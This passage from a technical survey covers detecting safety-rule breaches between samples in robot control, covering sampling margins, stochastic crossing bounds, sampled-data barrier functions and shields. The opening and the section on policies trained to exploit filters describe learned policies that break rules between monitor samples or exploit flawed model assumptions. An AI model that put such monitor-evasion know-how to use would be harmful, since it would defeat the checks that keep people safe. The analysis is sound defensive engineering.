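Training a policy against the monitor makes the problem worse, because the recordings then come from the behaviour that training selected. The rippling tool is 0.53 m away at all 101 samples, so the slope between consecutive samples is always zero. An engineer who estimated the tool's top speed from this log would get 0 m/s, set the margin to zero and pass a trajectory that breaks the rule 50 times. The policy's own 50 Hz data give a better estimate, but it is still too low. Over the first 20 ms of each dip, h falls from 0.030 to −0.002 m, an average of 1.6 m/s, although the tool starts at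 2 m/s.

If the software recalculated the constant after each round of training and used it to set the penalty's margin, motions that looked slow at the samples would reduce both the margin and the penalty. Estimates made before training avoid this feedback, but they describe states that the trained policy may no longer visit. Recordings can still refute a claimed limit, since one slope above 2 m/s shows that the tool's limit is wrong.

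### Tighter limits over a single step

A monitor needs to account only for motion that is possible near the current state before the next sample, whereas a global constant covers the fastest motion anywhere. For the last section's squared-distance predicate, h = d² − 0.25, the global constant came from distances of up to 3 m and required every sampled distance to be at least 0.92 m. But the tool can move only 0.1 m in half a sampling step, and between d − 0.1 and d + 0.1 the slope of h is at most 2(d + 0.1). Using this local constant reduces the required distance to 0.63 m.

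The current velocity gives another local bound. If the tool is approaching at 0.1 m/s, it can come at most 1 cm closer in the next 20 ms, 2 mm from its current speed and up to 8 mm more from acceleration. The global speed limit would allow 4 cm.

*Robust Decidability* extends this to nonlinear systems by enclosing all the states that the system could reach in one step. The starting point is the Euler prediction, x + τf(x, u), where the state would be if its rate of change stayed constant. Let λ be the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state. For an exactly known state and input and no disturbance, the true state lies within

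M(e^{λτ} − 1 − λτ)/λ

of the prediction, which is roughly Mλτ²/2 for short steps. A disturbance of size δ adds roughly δτ, and the paper has further terms for rounding states and inputs to a grid.

For the tool, in metres and seconds, M is about 40 and λ is 1. The formula gives 8 mm for a 20 ms step, the same as the direct calculation. It again omits the policy's Lipschitz constant, because a zero-order hold keeps u constant throughout the step. A monitor that samples less often than the policy updates has to repeat the calculation for each hold or allow for any permitted command.

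### Bounded acceleration

If the second derivative of h is never more than a, then between two neighbouring samples h can dip at most aΔ²/8 below the straight line that joins them.

To derive this, let s be the time since the first sample, ℓ(s) the straight line, and g(s) = h(s) − ℓ(s). The difference g is zero at both samples. A straight line has no second derivative to subtract, so g″ is at most a. Now add the parabola (a/2)s(Δ − s), whose second derivative is −a. The sum is zero at both samples and its second derivative is never positive, so it is a concave curve and cannot go below zero between them. Therefore

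h(s) ≥ ℓ(s) − (a/2)s(Δ − s) ≥ ℓ(s) − aΔ²/8,

because s(Δ − s) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals Δ²/4.

When the tool moves directly towards or away from the person, the largest dip between samples is 40 × 0.1²/8 = 0.05 m. The rippling tool dips by this much, from 0.03 to −0.02 m, so no smaller margin would be safe. The speed limit alone gave a margin of 0.1 m. For checks every 20 ms, the same formula gives the 2 mm mentioned earlier. The formula still holds if the acceleration jumps when the policy issues a new command, as long as the acceleration stays within its limit.

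For longer steps, the speed limit also reduces the required margin. At the lowest point of a dip, the rate of change of h is zero, and the nearer sample is at most Δ/2 away. Between that point and the sample, h can therefore rise by at most the distance the tool can travel from rest in that time. If the step exceeds 2v/a, where v is the top speed, the tool can reach top speed within Δ/2, and the largest dip is vΔ/2 − v²/(2a). For this tool, 2v/a is 0.1 s. At a step of 0.2 s, either limit alone would require a margin of 0.2 m, but together they require only 0.15 m.

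When a tool moves sideways past a point, its distance to that point can accelerate even if the tool does not. Suppose the tool passes the person in a straight line at v = 2 m/s, with a closest distance of d = 0.5 m. At the closest point, the second derivative of the distance is v²/d, or 8 m/s². Over 0.1 s, the distance dips by 1 cm, as in the earlier fly-past.

The derivation works in every direction, so the tool is never more than 5 cm from the straight line between its sampled positions. If the monitor receives those positions, it can check that the line stays at least 0.55 m from the person. If it receives only distances, it has to allow for a line up to 0.2 m long whose midpoint is closest to the person, so the samples must be at least √(0.55² + 0.1²) = 0.56 m away.

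### Sampling above the Nyquist rate

Engineers sometimes give a limit on a signal's frequency instead of its speed. But sampling above the Nyquist rate does not guarantee that the samples include the signal's peaks, as the sine wave in the discussion of Roop and colleagues showed.

The samples do limit the peaks, however. Wunder and Afrasiabi-Gorgani (2016), in *Overshooting and $L^1$-Norms of a Class of Nyquist Filters*, state the bound for any bounded signal with no frequency above f:

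largest absolute value of the signal ≤ largest absolute value of the samples × 1/cos(πfΔ).

With four samples per cycle of the highest frequency, the factor is 1.41, the same as for the earlier sine wave. As the sampling rate falls towards the Nyquist rate, the factor grows without limit. The arm that vibrated at 5 Hz under a 10 Hz monitor is the limiting case, because its samples are identical whatever the size of the vibration. Between two and four samples per cycle, 1/√(1 − 2fΔ) is a better factor. For a 4 Hz frequency limit and 10 Hz sampling, it is 2.24 instead of 3.24.

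Audio engineers routinely deal with signals that peak between samples. ITU (2023), a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union on measuring loudness, warns that most digital peak meters register only the largest sample. Playing the same analogue recording into such a meter twice can give different readings, because the samples fall at different points on the waveform. The recommended meter reconstructs intermediate values by raising the rate from 48,000 to 192,000 samples a second, then takes the largest. It can still read up to 0.69 decibels too low, so the true peak can be up to 8% above the reading.

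Suppose the tool's distance varies around 0.6 m with no frequency above 2 Hz, and no sample is more than 0.08 m from that value. With 10 Hz sampling, the true variation can be at most 1.24 times this sampled limit, or 0.099 m, so the tool stays at least 0.501 m away. However, the theorem requires a strict frequency limit and samples from all time, and a 10-second recording provides neither. A learned policy is also unlikely to produce band-limited motion, because the acceleration can jump at each update. Filtering the measurements before sampling would remove the high frequencies from the recording but not from the motion.

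### Impacts and mode switches

When the tool hits a table, its velocity may reverse within a millisecond. The position doesn't jump, so the 0.1 m margin derived from the speed limit remains valid, because it already allows for an instant reversal. The 0.05 m margin is no longer valid, because reversing from 2 m/s in a millisecond takes an acceleration of 4,000 m/s². For a rule about velocity or contact force, even a Lipschitz bound may be missing or too large to use.

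A mode switch can make h jump even when the tool is not moving. Suppose the limit is 0.3 m when the arm is in a slow mode and 0.5 m otherwise. If the arm leaves the slow mode with the tool 0.4 m away, h changes instantly from 0.1 to −0.1 m. If h can jump once per step by up to J, the motion bound becomes LΔ + J, and faster sampling cannot bring it below J.

With a log of every switch, the monitor can avoid this problem by evaluating h immediately before and after each switch and applying the motion bound only between switches. If the switching times are unknown but each mode lasts for some minimum time, Furia and Rossi's condition offers an alternative, because it limits how often truth values change rather than how far a signal moves. The timing becomes less precise, though, since carrying an "until" formula from samples to continuous time can widen its window by two sampling periods at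 the start and one at the end.

### Prohibitions on the action itself

Some prohibitions apply to the command, such as "never command a force above 30 N". A zero-order hold keeps the command constant between updates, so one check per update is enough, without any margin. However, the command can jump from one end of its range to the other at an update.

The 10 Hz monitor receives one command in five. The policy could command 0 N each time the monitor samples and 80 N in between, and a margin of less than 30 N on the sampled value would not reveal it. The software must therefore check every update and, for an action chunk, every target in the chunk. A rule about how quickly a command may change also needs the previous command, as in the racing study, where the harmful event was a reversal between two consecutive steering commands.

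The relevant updates may come from a lower-level controller instead of the policy. The networks in *Agentic Robot Creation* output target joint positions, and a faster control loop turns these into torques. The torque changes as the joint moves, even while the target stays constant, so a limit on torque has to be checked at the rate of that loop.

If the software can't check every update, the policy's Lipschitz constant helps bound how much the command can change between checks. Suppose the commanded force depends only on the current distance and changes by at most 50 N per metre. The tool moves at most 0.16 m in the 80 ms between a checked update and the last unchecked one after it, so the command changes by at most 8 N. Limiting the command to 22 N at the checked updates therefore keeps it within 30 N at the others. A policy that also takes its own previous action as input, like those in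 *Agentic Robot Creation*, would need a more careful calculation.

### Random disturbances

Wind or a rough floor can push a robot at random. A common model of this is Brownian motion, in which the displacement over a time t is normally distributed with standard deviation σ√t and does not depend on earlier displacements. If the tool's distance follows this model with σ = 0.1 m/√s, its typical displacement between samples at 10 Hz is 3.2 cm.

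Brownian motion has no Lipschitz constant. *Brownian Motion with a Pulse* (2024) gives Paul Lévy's result that, for σ = 1, the largest displacement over any period shorter than δ within one unit of time is close to √(2δ ln(1/δ)) when δ is small. Dividing by δ gives an average speed of about 30 over a period of 0.01 and about 430 over 0.0001, and the speed keeps growing as the period shrinks. So no finite margin can rule out a breach, but a margin can make one unlikely.

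The calculation uses the reflection principle. After a Brownian path first reaches a line at distance d, it is equally likely to move in either direction, so of the paths that reach the line before time t, half finish beyond it and half finish short of it. Every path that finishes beyond the line must have reached it, so the probability of reaching it is twice the probability of finishing beyond it. A single check at time t would therefore miss half of the paths that reach the line.

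The same idea works when the values at both samples are known. Suppose h is h₁ at one sample and h₂ at the next, both positive. For every path that touches zero on the way, flip the part after the first contact, so that the path ends at −h₂ instead of h₂. This matches the paths that touch zero and end at h₂ with all the paths that end at −h₂. The flipped paths cover a displacement of h₁ + h₂ instead of h₁ − h₂, and the ratio of the two normal densities is the probability of a crossing:

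exp(−[(h₁ + h₂)² − (h₁ − h₂)²]/(2σ²Δ)) = exp(−2h₁h₂/(σ²Δ)).

If h = 0.03 m at both samples, the probability of a breach between them is exp(−1.8), or about 0.165. If h were 0.03 m at all 101 samples, at least one breach in the 10 seconds would be almost certain. *On Markov chain approximations for computing boundary crossing probabilities of diffusion processes* (Liang and Borovkov, 2021) uses the same formula for a limit that moves at constant speed between samples, with h₁ and h₂ as the gaps at the two samples.

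When the values at both samples are equal, a crossing probability of p corresponds to a margin of σ√(Δ ln(1/p)/2). To keep the risk over 10 seconds below 1%, p has to be about 0.0001 for each of the 100 intervals, which gives a margin of 6.8 cm. The table compares this with the margins for bounded speed and bounded acceleration along a line.

| Assumption about the motion | Margin | At Δ = 100 ms | At Δ = 25 ms |
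|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 2 m/s | LΔ/2 | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Acceleration of at most 40 m/s² | aΔ²/8 | 5 cm | 0.3 cm |
| Brownian motion with σ = 0.1 m/√s, 1% risk in 10 s | σ√(Δ ln(1/p)/2) | 6.8 cm | 3.6 cm |

Sampling four times as often divides the first margin by 4 and the second by 16, but only roughly halves the third. The typical displacement of Brownian motion is proportional to √Δ, and the third margin shrinks slightly less than this because p must also be smaller when there are more intervals.

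If the tool both accelerates under the policy's control and wanders at random, the margin needed is the sum of the two margins, 5 + 6.8 = 11.8 cm. When every sample is at least that far outside the limit, the risk of an unseen breach is still at most about 1%.

### Estimating the risk in continuous time

Motion planners that account for noise often limit the probability of a collision, which is called a chance constraint. Many check this constraint only at discrete times. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2022) measures the resulting errors for a simulated ground robot that follows a planned path without feedback while Brownian noise pushes it off course.

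For each segment of the path, Patil and Tanaka replace the obstacle with everything beyond a straight line that touches the obstacle at its closest point to the segment. The robot's deviation towards that line is a one-dimensional Brownian motion, so the reflection principle applies. An earlier method by Ariu and colleagues counted all crossings since the start of the run, even when calculating the risk for a single segment. Patil and Tanaka count only crossings within each segment, then add up the risks. Their second bound also subtracts a lower bound on the probability that the robot crosses in two neighbouring segments, which the sum would count twice.

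The bounds were tested on 100 planned paths in random environments. Simulating each path 100,000 times at a fine time step gave an average collision probability of 0.27.

| Method | Average error | Paths with no underestimate | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks at discrete times, coarsest grid | −0.14 | 28% | 0.14 s |
| Sum of risks at discrete times, finest grid | +2.98 | 100% | 2.87 s |
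| Ariu and colleagues | +0.97 | 100% | 1.39 s |
| Patil and Tanaka, first bound | +0.66 | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Patil and Tanaka, second bound | +0.28 | 100% | 2.23 s |

The coarse grid misses about half of the risk. The fine grid misses less, but it adds up the risks at neighbouring instants as though they were separate, so it counts the same risk many times when a path stays inside an obstacle for a while. Its average estimate is 3.25, although a probability cannot exceed 1. With an intermediate grid, the average error is almost zero, but the method still underestimates the risk on 41% of the paths.

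The second bound never underestimated the risk, but it averaged about twice the simulated value. The simulations took 101.5 seconds per path and checked for collisions only at discrete times, so they may have missed some. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) criticises Ariu and colleagues' method for assuming that the state itself follows a Brownian motion. It proposes an approximation based on the time of first contact that also handles nonlinear systems.

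Checking more often is an inefficient way to reduce the error in simulations. Liang and Borovkov report that with testing for crossings only at n grid points, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many points. When they combined a more accurate model of each step with the crossing formula for the time between points, the error in their numerical tests shrank in proportion to 1/n², so four times as many points reduced it by a factor of 16.

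Finance has a simpler correction for barrier options, which are contracts that start or end if a price reaches a set level. Many contracts check the price only once a day, while the standard formulas assume continuous monitoring. *Constant-Depth Quantum Barrier Option Pricing via a Static Bivariate Oracle Framework* (2026) uses a correction by Broadie, Glasserman and Kou, which moves the barrier by 0.5826σ√Δ on a logarithmic scale. The constant is the average distance of a sampled path past the barrier, in units of σ√Δ, at the first sample beyond it.

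For the wandering tool, the shift is 1.8 cm. To estimate how often the tool comes within 0.5 m in continuous time, an engineer could count the runs in which any sample is closer than 0.518 m. This corrects the estimated frequency over many runs, whereas the 6.8 cm margin limits the risk in each run. According to the 2026 paper, the shift removes the sampling error entirely, but *Continuity correction for barrier options in jump-diffusion models* (2010) proves only that the remaining error shrinks faster than √Δ. The same shift works for random motion with jumps, provided the jumps are not infinitely frequent. Samples can miss a jump only if something brings the path back before the next check, and two jumps in one short step are rare.

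## Controllers and shields that keep a system safe through the whole interval

A monitor applies its margin to samples it already has, but a safety filter must check before each hold whether the policy's command could lead to a breach. This requires a motion bound, as before, and a model of how commands change the motion.

### The barrier condition at update times only

Brunke and colleagues' filter limited how fast a control barrier function could fall. With the function written as b, the simplest form of this continuous-time condition is

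ḃ ≥ −γb,

where γ is a positive constant. If this holds at every instant, b can shrink no faster than b(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

For the tool, h itself would be a poor choice of b. Its rate of change is the tool's current speed, which an acceleration command cannot change instantly, so in any given state the condition would permit either every command or none. Control engineers say that such a constraint has a high relative degree, meaning that the command appears only after they differentiate more than once. A better choice subtracts the braking distance:

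b = h − v²/80,

where v is the speed towards the person in m/s and 80 is twice the maximum braking of 40 m/s². When the tool is moving away, b is simply h. As long as b is not negative, full braking can still stop the tool in time. If the command is a braking acceleration u, then ḃ = −v(1 − u/40) while the tool approaches.

The breach at 3.0 s shows how a filter can fail under a zero-order hold. At 2.98 s the tool was coasting at 2 m/s with h = 0.06 m, so b was 0.01 m. With γ = 200 per second, b was allowed to fall at up to 2 m/s, the speed at which the tool was already coasting, so the filter passed the command. The actuator held it for 20 ms, and b ended at −0.03 m. A filter that recomputed continuously would have begun to brake immediately, because the permitted rate shrinks as b does.

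A smaller γ would have prevented this breach but not all others. With γ = 50, the filter would have required at least 30 m/s² of braking at 2.98 s, leaving b at 1.5 mm. But if the tool is approaching at 1 m/s with b = 40 mm, the same filter permits full acceleration towards the person, and 20 ms later b is −16 mm.

### Subtracting a margin for the hold

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, make the condition stricter at each update:

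ḃ ≥ −γb + ν.

They call ν the controller margin. It measures how much stricter the filter's condition is than the continuous-time condition, and a larger ν forces stronger corrections. They also define a physical margin, the largest value of b at which the stricter condition already prevents b from decreasing further. This is the depth of the strip along the edge of the safe set that the filter may close off. If ν is constant, the physical margin equals ν/γ.

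They compare four ways to calculate ν. Let T be the length of the hold and M the greatest speed of the state.

- **Exponential margin:** (l₁M/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1), from earlier work by Shaw Cortez and colleagues. Here l₂ limits how fast ḃ can change with the state, and l₁ also includes the change in γb.
- **Linear margin:** l₁MT. The state moves at most MT during the hold, so the exponential is unnecessary.
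- **Reachable-set margin:** the most that the condition can actually deteriorate between a state and any state reachable from it within one hold.
- **Second-derivative margin:** Tη/2, where η is the fastest rate at which ḃ can fall. This version sets γ to c/T, with c between 0 and 1.

The exponential, linear and reachable-set margins keep the continuous-time condition true throughout the hold. The second-derivative margin only keeps b from becoming negative, which is all that safety requires. At time s after an update where b = b_k, the bound on the second derivative gives

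b(s) ≥ b_k + sḃ_k − ηs²/2 ≥ (1 − cs/T)b_k + ηs(T − s)/2.

Neither term on the right can be negative during the hold. The second term is the parabola from the derivation for bounded acceleration.

A global margin uses the worst constants anywhere in the safe set. A local margin uses the worst constants among the states reachable within one hold, so it is never larger. However, the filter has to compute the local margin while the system runs. Breeden and colleagues calculated the global margins for a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive around a disc of radius 10, and for a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument without pointing it near the sun. The hold lasted 0.1 time units. The physical margins in the table are the smallest that any choice of γ allows.

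| Global margin | Controller margin, robot | Physical margin, robot | Controller margin, spacecraft | Physical margin, spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Linear | 570 | 0.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Reachable-set | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Second-derivative | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

The robot turned away from its target with the exponential or linear margin, because a vehicle with a top speed of 5 cannot come near an obstacle under a controller margin of 570. When a second obstacle left a corridor only 0.3 wide, the robot got through with either version of the second-derivative margin but stopped with the best of the others. Shortening the hold to 0.01 divides the linear physical margin by 10 and the second-derivative one by 100.

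The difference is just as large for the tool. Its state includes velocity, so M is about 40, and the linear margin closes off a strip at least 0.8 m deep for any γ. Accelerating towards the person reduces ḃ at a rate of at most 80 m/s², so with c = 1 the second-derivative margin closes off T²η/2 = 1.6 cm. This equals the overshoot in the example with γ = 50.

### When no command passes

A stricter condition can rule out every command. Inside the 1.6 cm strip, it requires b to rise, but full braking can only keep b constant while the tool approaches. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted command always exists if T is no longer than c/γ or 2m/η and, at every safe state, some command beats the continuous-time condition by a fixed amount m, a margin the tool does not have.

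Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, use a backup controller that can bring the system to a small region known to be safe. They define the safe set as all the states from which the backup controller, with its own zero-order hold, would reach that region without a violation. Their filter checks the barrier condition at every state the system could reach during one hold period under any permitted input. If no input satisfies this condition, the backup controller takes over.

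Full braking can serve as the tool's backup, because b does not fall while the tool brakes. At 2.98 s, b is 0.01 m and no command satisfies the second-derivative condition, so the tool brakes fully and stops 0.51 m from the person.

Singletary and colleagues also allow for errors in the measured state and for a known delay before a command takes effect, and demonstrate the method on a simulated Segway. Others have adapted the hold correction to different kinds of constraint. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a second-order Taylor expansion for constraints of high relative degree. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the change during the hold for groups of robots, some of which may be adversarial.

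### Predicting the value at the next sample

Instead of limiting the rate of change now, a filter can predict b at the end of the hold. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require

b(next sample) ≥ (1 − c)·b(now) + δ,

again with c between 0 and 1 in the linear case. The term δ must be at least the bound on the gradient of b, times the bound on the speed of the state, times T. If b is not negative now, it will be at least δ at the next sample. It cannot have been negative in between, because it would then have had to rise by more than δ in less than T. The same argument applies to every later hold.

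Without δ, this is the barrier condition for discrete-time systems. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that the discrete-time condition enforces safety only at the samples and may allow transient violations between them. The paper extends the zero-order version to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

For the tool, multiplying the separate bounds on gradient and speed gives a δ of 0.8 m, because acceleration dominates the speed of the state. The proof also works with a direct limit on how fast b changes, which is 4 m/s and reduces δ to 8 cm. After the first hold, b is at least δ at both ends of every interval, so the half-step argument from the earlier section reduces δ to 4 cm.

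The zero-order condition also covers rules about the command itself. If b depends on the command, it can jump at an update, so its value just before the jump gives no information about its value just after. Tan and colleagues therefore evaluate the new command at the end of its hold. The command is constant during the hold, so only the movement of the state can change b, and δ covers the whole hold, back to the moment just after the jump. The half-step saving no longer applies, because only the end of the hold has a guaranteed margin.

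Their example is a wheeled robot on uneven ground, which tips over if its speed multiplied by its turning rate, both of which are commands, is too high for the slope. In simulation, the original controller would have rolled the robot over on parts of its route, and the filter prevented this.

The prediction can come from a linearised model, numerical integration or many simulations run in parallel on candidate commands. Any bound on the prediction error has to be added to δ. For the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, this error is proportional to T⁵. A cruder method can leave the command out of the prediction. A single Euler step, for example, moves the tool at its current speed and ignores the new acceleration.

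Tan and colleagues present the method as a simple way to handle constraints of high relative degree, since it needs no derivatives of b. However, their definition assumes that every state has a permitted command, and the plain distance does not satisfy this. If the tool is approaching at 2 m/s with h = 0.03 m, even full braking cannot prevent a breach. The designer must still include the braking distance in b or restrict the starting states.

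One of their simulations also does not meet the conditions of their theorem. A vehicle starts at speed 2 and must not pass position 10, with updates every 0.1 s. The theorem requires δ to be at least 0.2 at that speed, but the simulation used 0.01. The vehicle stayed within the limit, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

### Accepting a small violation

Engineers often rely on fast updates and accept whatever small violations remain. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, turn this habit, known as practical safety, into a theorem. For any tolerance d, a short enough hold keeps b at −d or above. With a linear barrier condition, it is enough that

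T ≤ γd/(LKB),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the controller, K limits how strongly the command affects ḃ, and B limits the speed of the state. Halving the hold therefore halves the guaranteed size of the violation. If even a brief violation would cause harm, the designer can move the limit outwards by d first. A controller that enforces 0.51 m with a tolerance of 1 cm keeps the tool at least 0.5 m away.

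Unlike the margins above, this bound depends on the controller's Lipschitz constant. The proof compares the held command with the one the controller would issue at the current state, so it does not cover a network whose output switches abruptly.

Bahati and colleagues also describe a way to avoid violations altogether. They add a push of strength 1/ε in the direction that increases b, and show that this protects the original safe set if the hold is shorter than μ/(B(εL + K′)). Here μ is the command's smallest influence on ḃ near the boundary, and K′ bounds how fast this influence changes with the state. A smaller ε gives a stronger push but also larger commands, which increase B. The method cannot work where the influence vanishes, as it did for Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor at zero vertical speed.

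Bahati and colleagues tested their adjusted controller on a simulated car following another car. When the simulation started exactly at the limit, the original controller broke the rule at every update rate they tried, while the adjusted one stayed safe even at slow rates. In a second experiment, which started inside the safe set, the adjusted controller still broke the rule when updates were too slow. They acknowledge that the constants in their bound are hard to find in practice.

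### Time windows as moving barriers

An STL prohibition applies only during its time window, so its barrier has to change with time. Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, write the barrier as b(x, t) and include its own rate of change in the condition:

(∂b/∂x)·ẋ + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero.

For "always", b must not exceed h at any time in the window, but it may exceed h beforehand. Suppose the 0.5 m rule applies from 2 s to 10 s and the tool starts 0.3 m from the person. The designer can set b to the distance minus r(t), where r grows from 0.3 to 0.5 m in the first two seconds and then stays at 0.5 m. If b never becomes negative, the tool is at least 0.5 m away when the rule begins.

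For "eventually", b needs to be no greater than h at only one moment in the window. In Lindemann and Dimarogonas's example, a robot starts 10 units from a point and must come within 5 units of it at some time between 5 and 15 s. The barrier confines the robot to a disc around the point, and the disc's radius shrinks from 10 to 5 units over the 15 seconds. "Until" combines an "always" barrier with an "eventually" barrier.

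To enforce several barriers at once, they use a smooth function that is never greater than the smallest of them:

−ln(e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂) + …).

The sign of this function can depend on the units. If b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5 m, the function is −0.19, so a filter that works in metres would treat a tool half a metre clear of both limits as unsafe. In centimetres, the value is 49.3 instead of 50. Each barrier is dropped at the end of its window so that finished tasks do not constrain later ones.

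The method covers "always", "eventually" and "until" applied to predicates, negated predicates and combinations of these joined by "and", as well as several such formulas joined by "and". It excludes "or" and nested temporal operators, so it covers the prohibition on the tool but not Maler and Ničković's circuit rule or the formula that tolerates breaches of up to 20 ms. The later method for the full class of STL formulas, described earlier, removes these restrictions.

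Even when a formula has the right form, there may be points where no command satisfies the condition. If a robot must avoid a disc and also reach a target on the far side of it, the two barriers can require motion in exactly opposite directions at a point in front of the disc. The same problem arises when a tool has to get past a person.

The proof also assumes that the controller updates continuously and that its commands are unlimited and can move the state in any direction immediately. In the simulation, five robots completed a 90-second task with updates at 100 Hz, but the filter had no margin for motion between updates. The corrections for a hold can provide that margin if they include the movement of the barrier. For example, if r(t) grows at 0.1 m/s and the tool can approach at 2 m/s, b can fall at 2.1 m/s.

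### Shields computed from a grid of states

The filters above evaluate a formula at each update, but a shield can instead look up the permitted actions in a precomputed table. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds such tables for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Its main example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 s a player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving no faster than 1 m/s.

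The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide all combinations of height and velocity into small cells, and mark every cell that contains a forbidden state as unsafe.
2. For each cell and action, find the cells in which the ball could be at the next decision.
3. Mark a cell as unsafe if every action there could lead to an unsafe cell. Repeat until no more cells change.
4. In each remaining cell, permit the actions that lead only to other remaining cells.

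Step 2 is undecidable for many hybrid systems, so Brorholt and colleagues approximate it by simulating the motion from evenly spaced points in each cell.

The simulation includes the motion between decisions, but the algorithm records only the cell where that motion ends. The paper's definition of a safe run likewise requires legal states only at the decisions. A ball that leaves the ground at 0.9 m/s is dead at that moment, but 0.1 s later it is 4 cm up and no longer counts as dead. This does no harm in the example, because a ball that low can never be hit again and will count as dead at a later decision.

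The same method would protect the tool less well, because the tool can recover from a breach. With decisions every 20 ms, the shield would allow the 2 mm dips calculated earlier, and the tool could cross a forbidden strip almost 4 cm wide. Another of the paper's test cases, a voltage converter whose output must stay within 0.5 V of 15 V, has the same gap, because an excursion that ended before the next decision would count as safe.

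Brorholt and colleagues tested the ball's shield by letting an agent choose actions at random for a million runs. They found an unsafe run with cells 0.02 wide and two simulation points per dimension, but none with four or more points per dimension. A million runs without a failure imply, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.9995% of such runs are safe.

They also compared their method with JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. With cells 0.01 wide, JuliaReach took 41 hours, while simulation from four points per dimension took 19 minutes. The JuliaReach shield is safe by construction, but only under the same definition of a safe run.

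In the experiments, larger penalties for unsafe behaviour during training made unshielded policies safer but did not guarantee safety. Policies trained with the shield performed better than those given it afterwards. On a task in which one car follows another, the average cost was 6,912 when the shield was present during training and 11,371 when it was added later.

In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) automate the method in a tool that also allows the time between decisions to vary. Their model of the ball records failures that happen between decisions. It enters a location called Stop as soon as a bounce is too slow and stays there, so the failure can still be detected at the next decision. A designer could similarly add a "too close" location that the model enters whenever the distance falls below 0.5 m and never leaves. The simulator would then have to detect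 the crossing, which would depend on its integration step.

In *UPPAAL COSHY*, a policy trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs were unsafe. A policy trained under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds. None of its 10,000 runs were unsafe, so its probability of failure is below 0.053% with 99% confidence. The tool also merged the ball's 1.43 million cells into 2,972 larger regions, making the table small enough for an embedded device.

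### Shields for continuous actions

A shield cannot list every action if the actions are continuous. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) use an optimiser to replace an unsafe action with a safe one close to the original. Their logic advances in discrete steps, but some of its rules describe the motion within a step. At each step, a wheeled robot turns and then drives straight. The shield forbids a right turn if a distance sensor detects an obstacle in the area that the largest possible right turn would sweep. It also limits the forward movement to the clear distance ahead.

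These rules cover the space the robot passes through, not just where it ends up, so they protect against collisions that happen between decisions. This protection depends on the robot turning and driving exactly as the model assumes. If it drove and turned at the same time, it would sweep a different area.

Kim and colleagues also check before deployment whether a safe action exists for every possible observation. In one configuration, the shield found a safe action throughout 500 test episodes, but the check showed that the shield could still fail to find one.

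*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the motion. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach during the hold under any disturbance in the model. A mask limits the policy to actions for which all these states satisfy the constraints and those at the end of the hold allow the system to continue safely. Approximation errors can only enlarge the calculated set, so they make the mask stricter.

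### Policies trained to exploit the filter

The guarantees of Breeden and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, Singletary and colleagues and *Excluding the Irrelevant* apply to every sequence of permitted commands. The policy only proposes commands, so the proofs do not depend on how it works and hold even if it was trained to break the rule between updates.

The other guarantees are narrower. Bahati and colleagues' guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant for the controller, and Lindemann and Dimarogonas's requires continuous updates. The shields that Brorholt and colleagues build from simulations have only statistical support, because the simulations can miss a transition into an unsafe cell. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with random actions because a trained policy might have learned to behave safely, which would make the test easier. A policy rewarded for reaching forbidden states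 would be a harder test, because it could learn to reach a missed transition in every episode, even one that random actions may almost never reach.

A policy cannot violate a correctly proved guarantee while the proof's assumptions hold, but training can produce a policy that exploits errors in those assumptions. The model must be accurate or have a known error bound, and the system must start in the safe set. Suppose the filter is designed for a tool that brakes at 40 m/s², but with the arm extended the tool brakes at only 36 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 5.6 cm instead of 5 cm. If being close to the person increases the policy's reward, training may favour fast approaches with the arm extended.

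Each command must also be held no longer than the filter was designed for, and a Wi-Fi link like the one Mahmood and colleagues timed could not ensure this. The backup controller must therefore run close enough to the motors to work when the connection fails, and the policy must have no other way to send commands to the motors.

Finally, a shield needs accurate information about the state. Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a policy that could not see obstacles and collided in 78% of runs. With the collision rules alone, the shield reduced this to zero. When they added rules against repeating the same movements, the policy reached its target more often, but about 1% of runs ended in a collision. They attribute these collisions to obstacles that the robot's distance sensors failed to detect, and say that more sensors would prevent them.

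## Planning trajectories that satisfy the formula in continuous time

The filters in the previous section act on one command at a time. A planner computes a whole trajectory before the robot moves, so it can also handle requirements such as reaching a target behind an obstacle by a deadline. Like a filter, it must reduce a formula about every instant to a problem a computer can solve.

### Why most planners constrain only grid points

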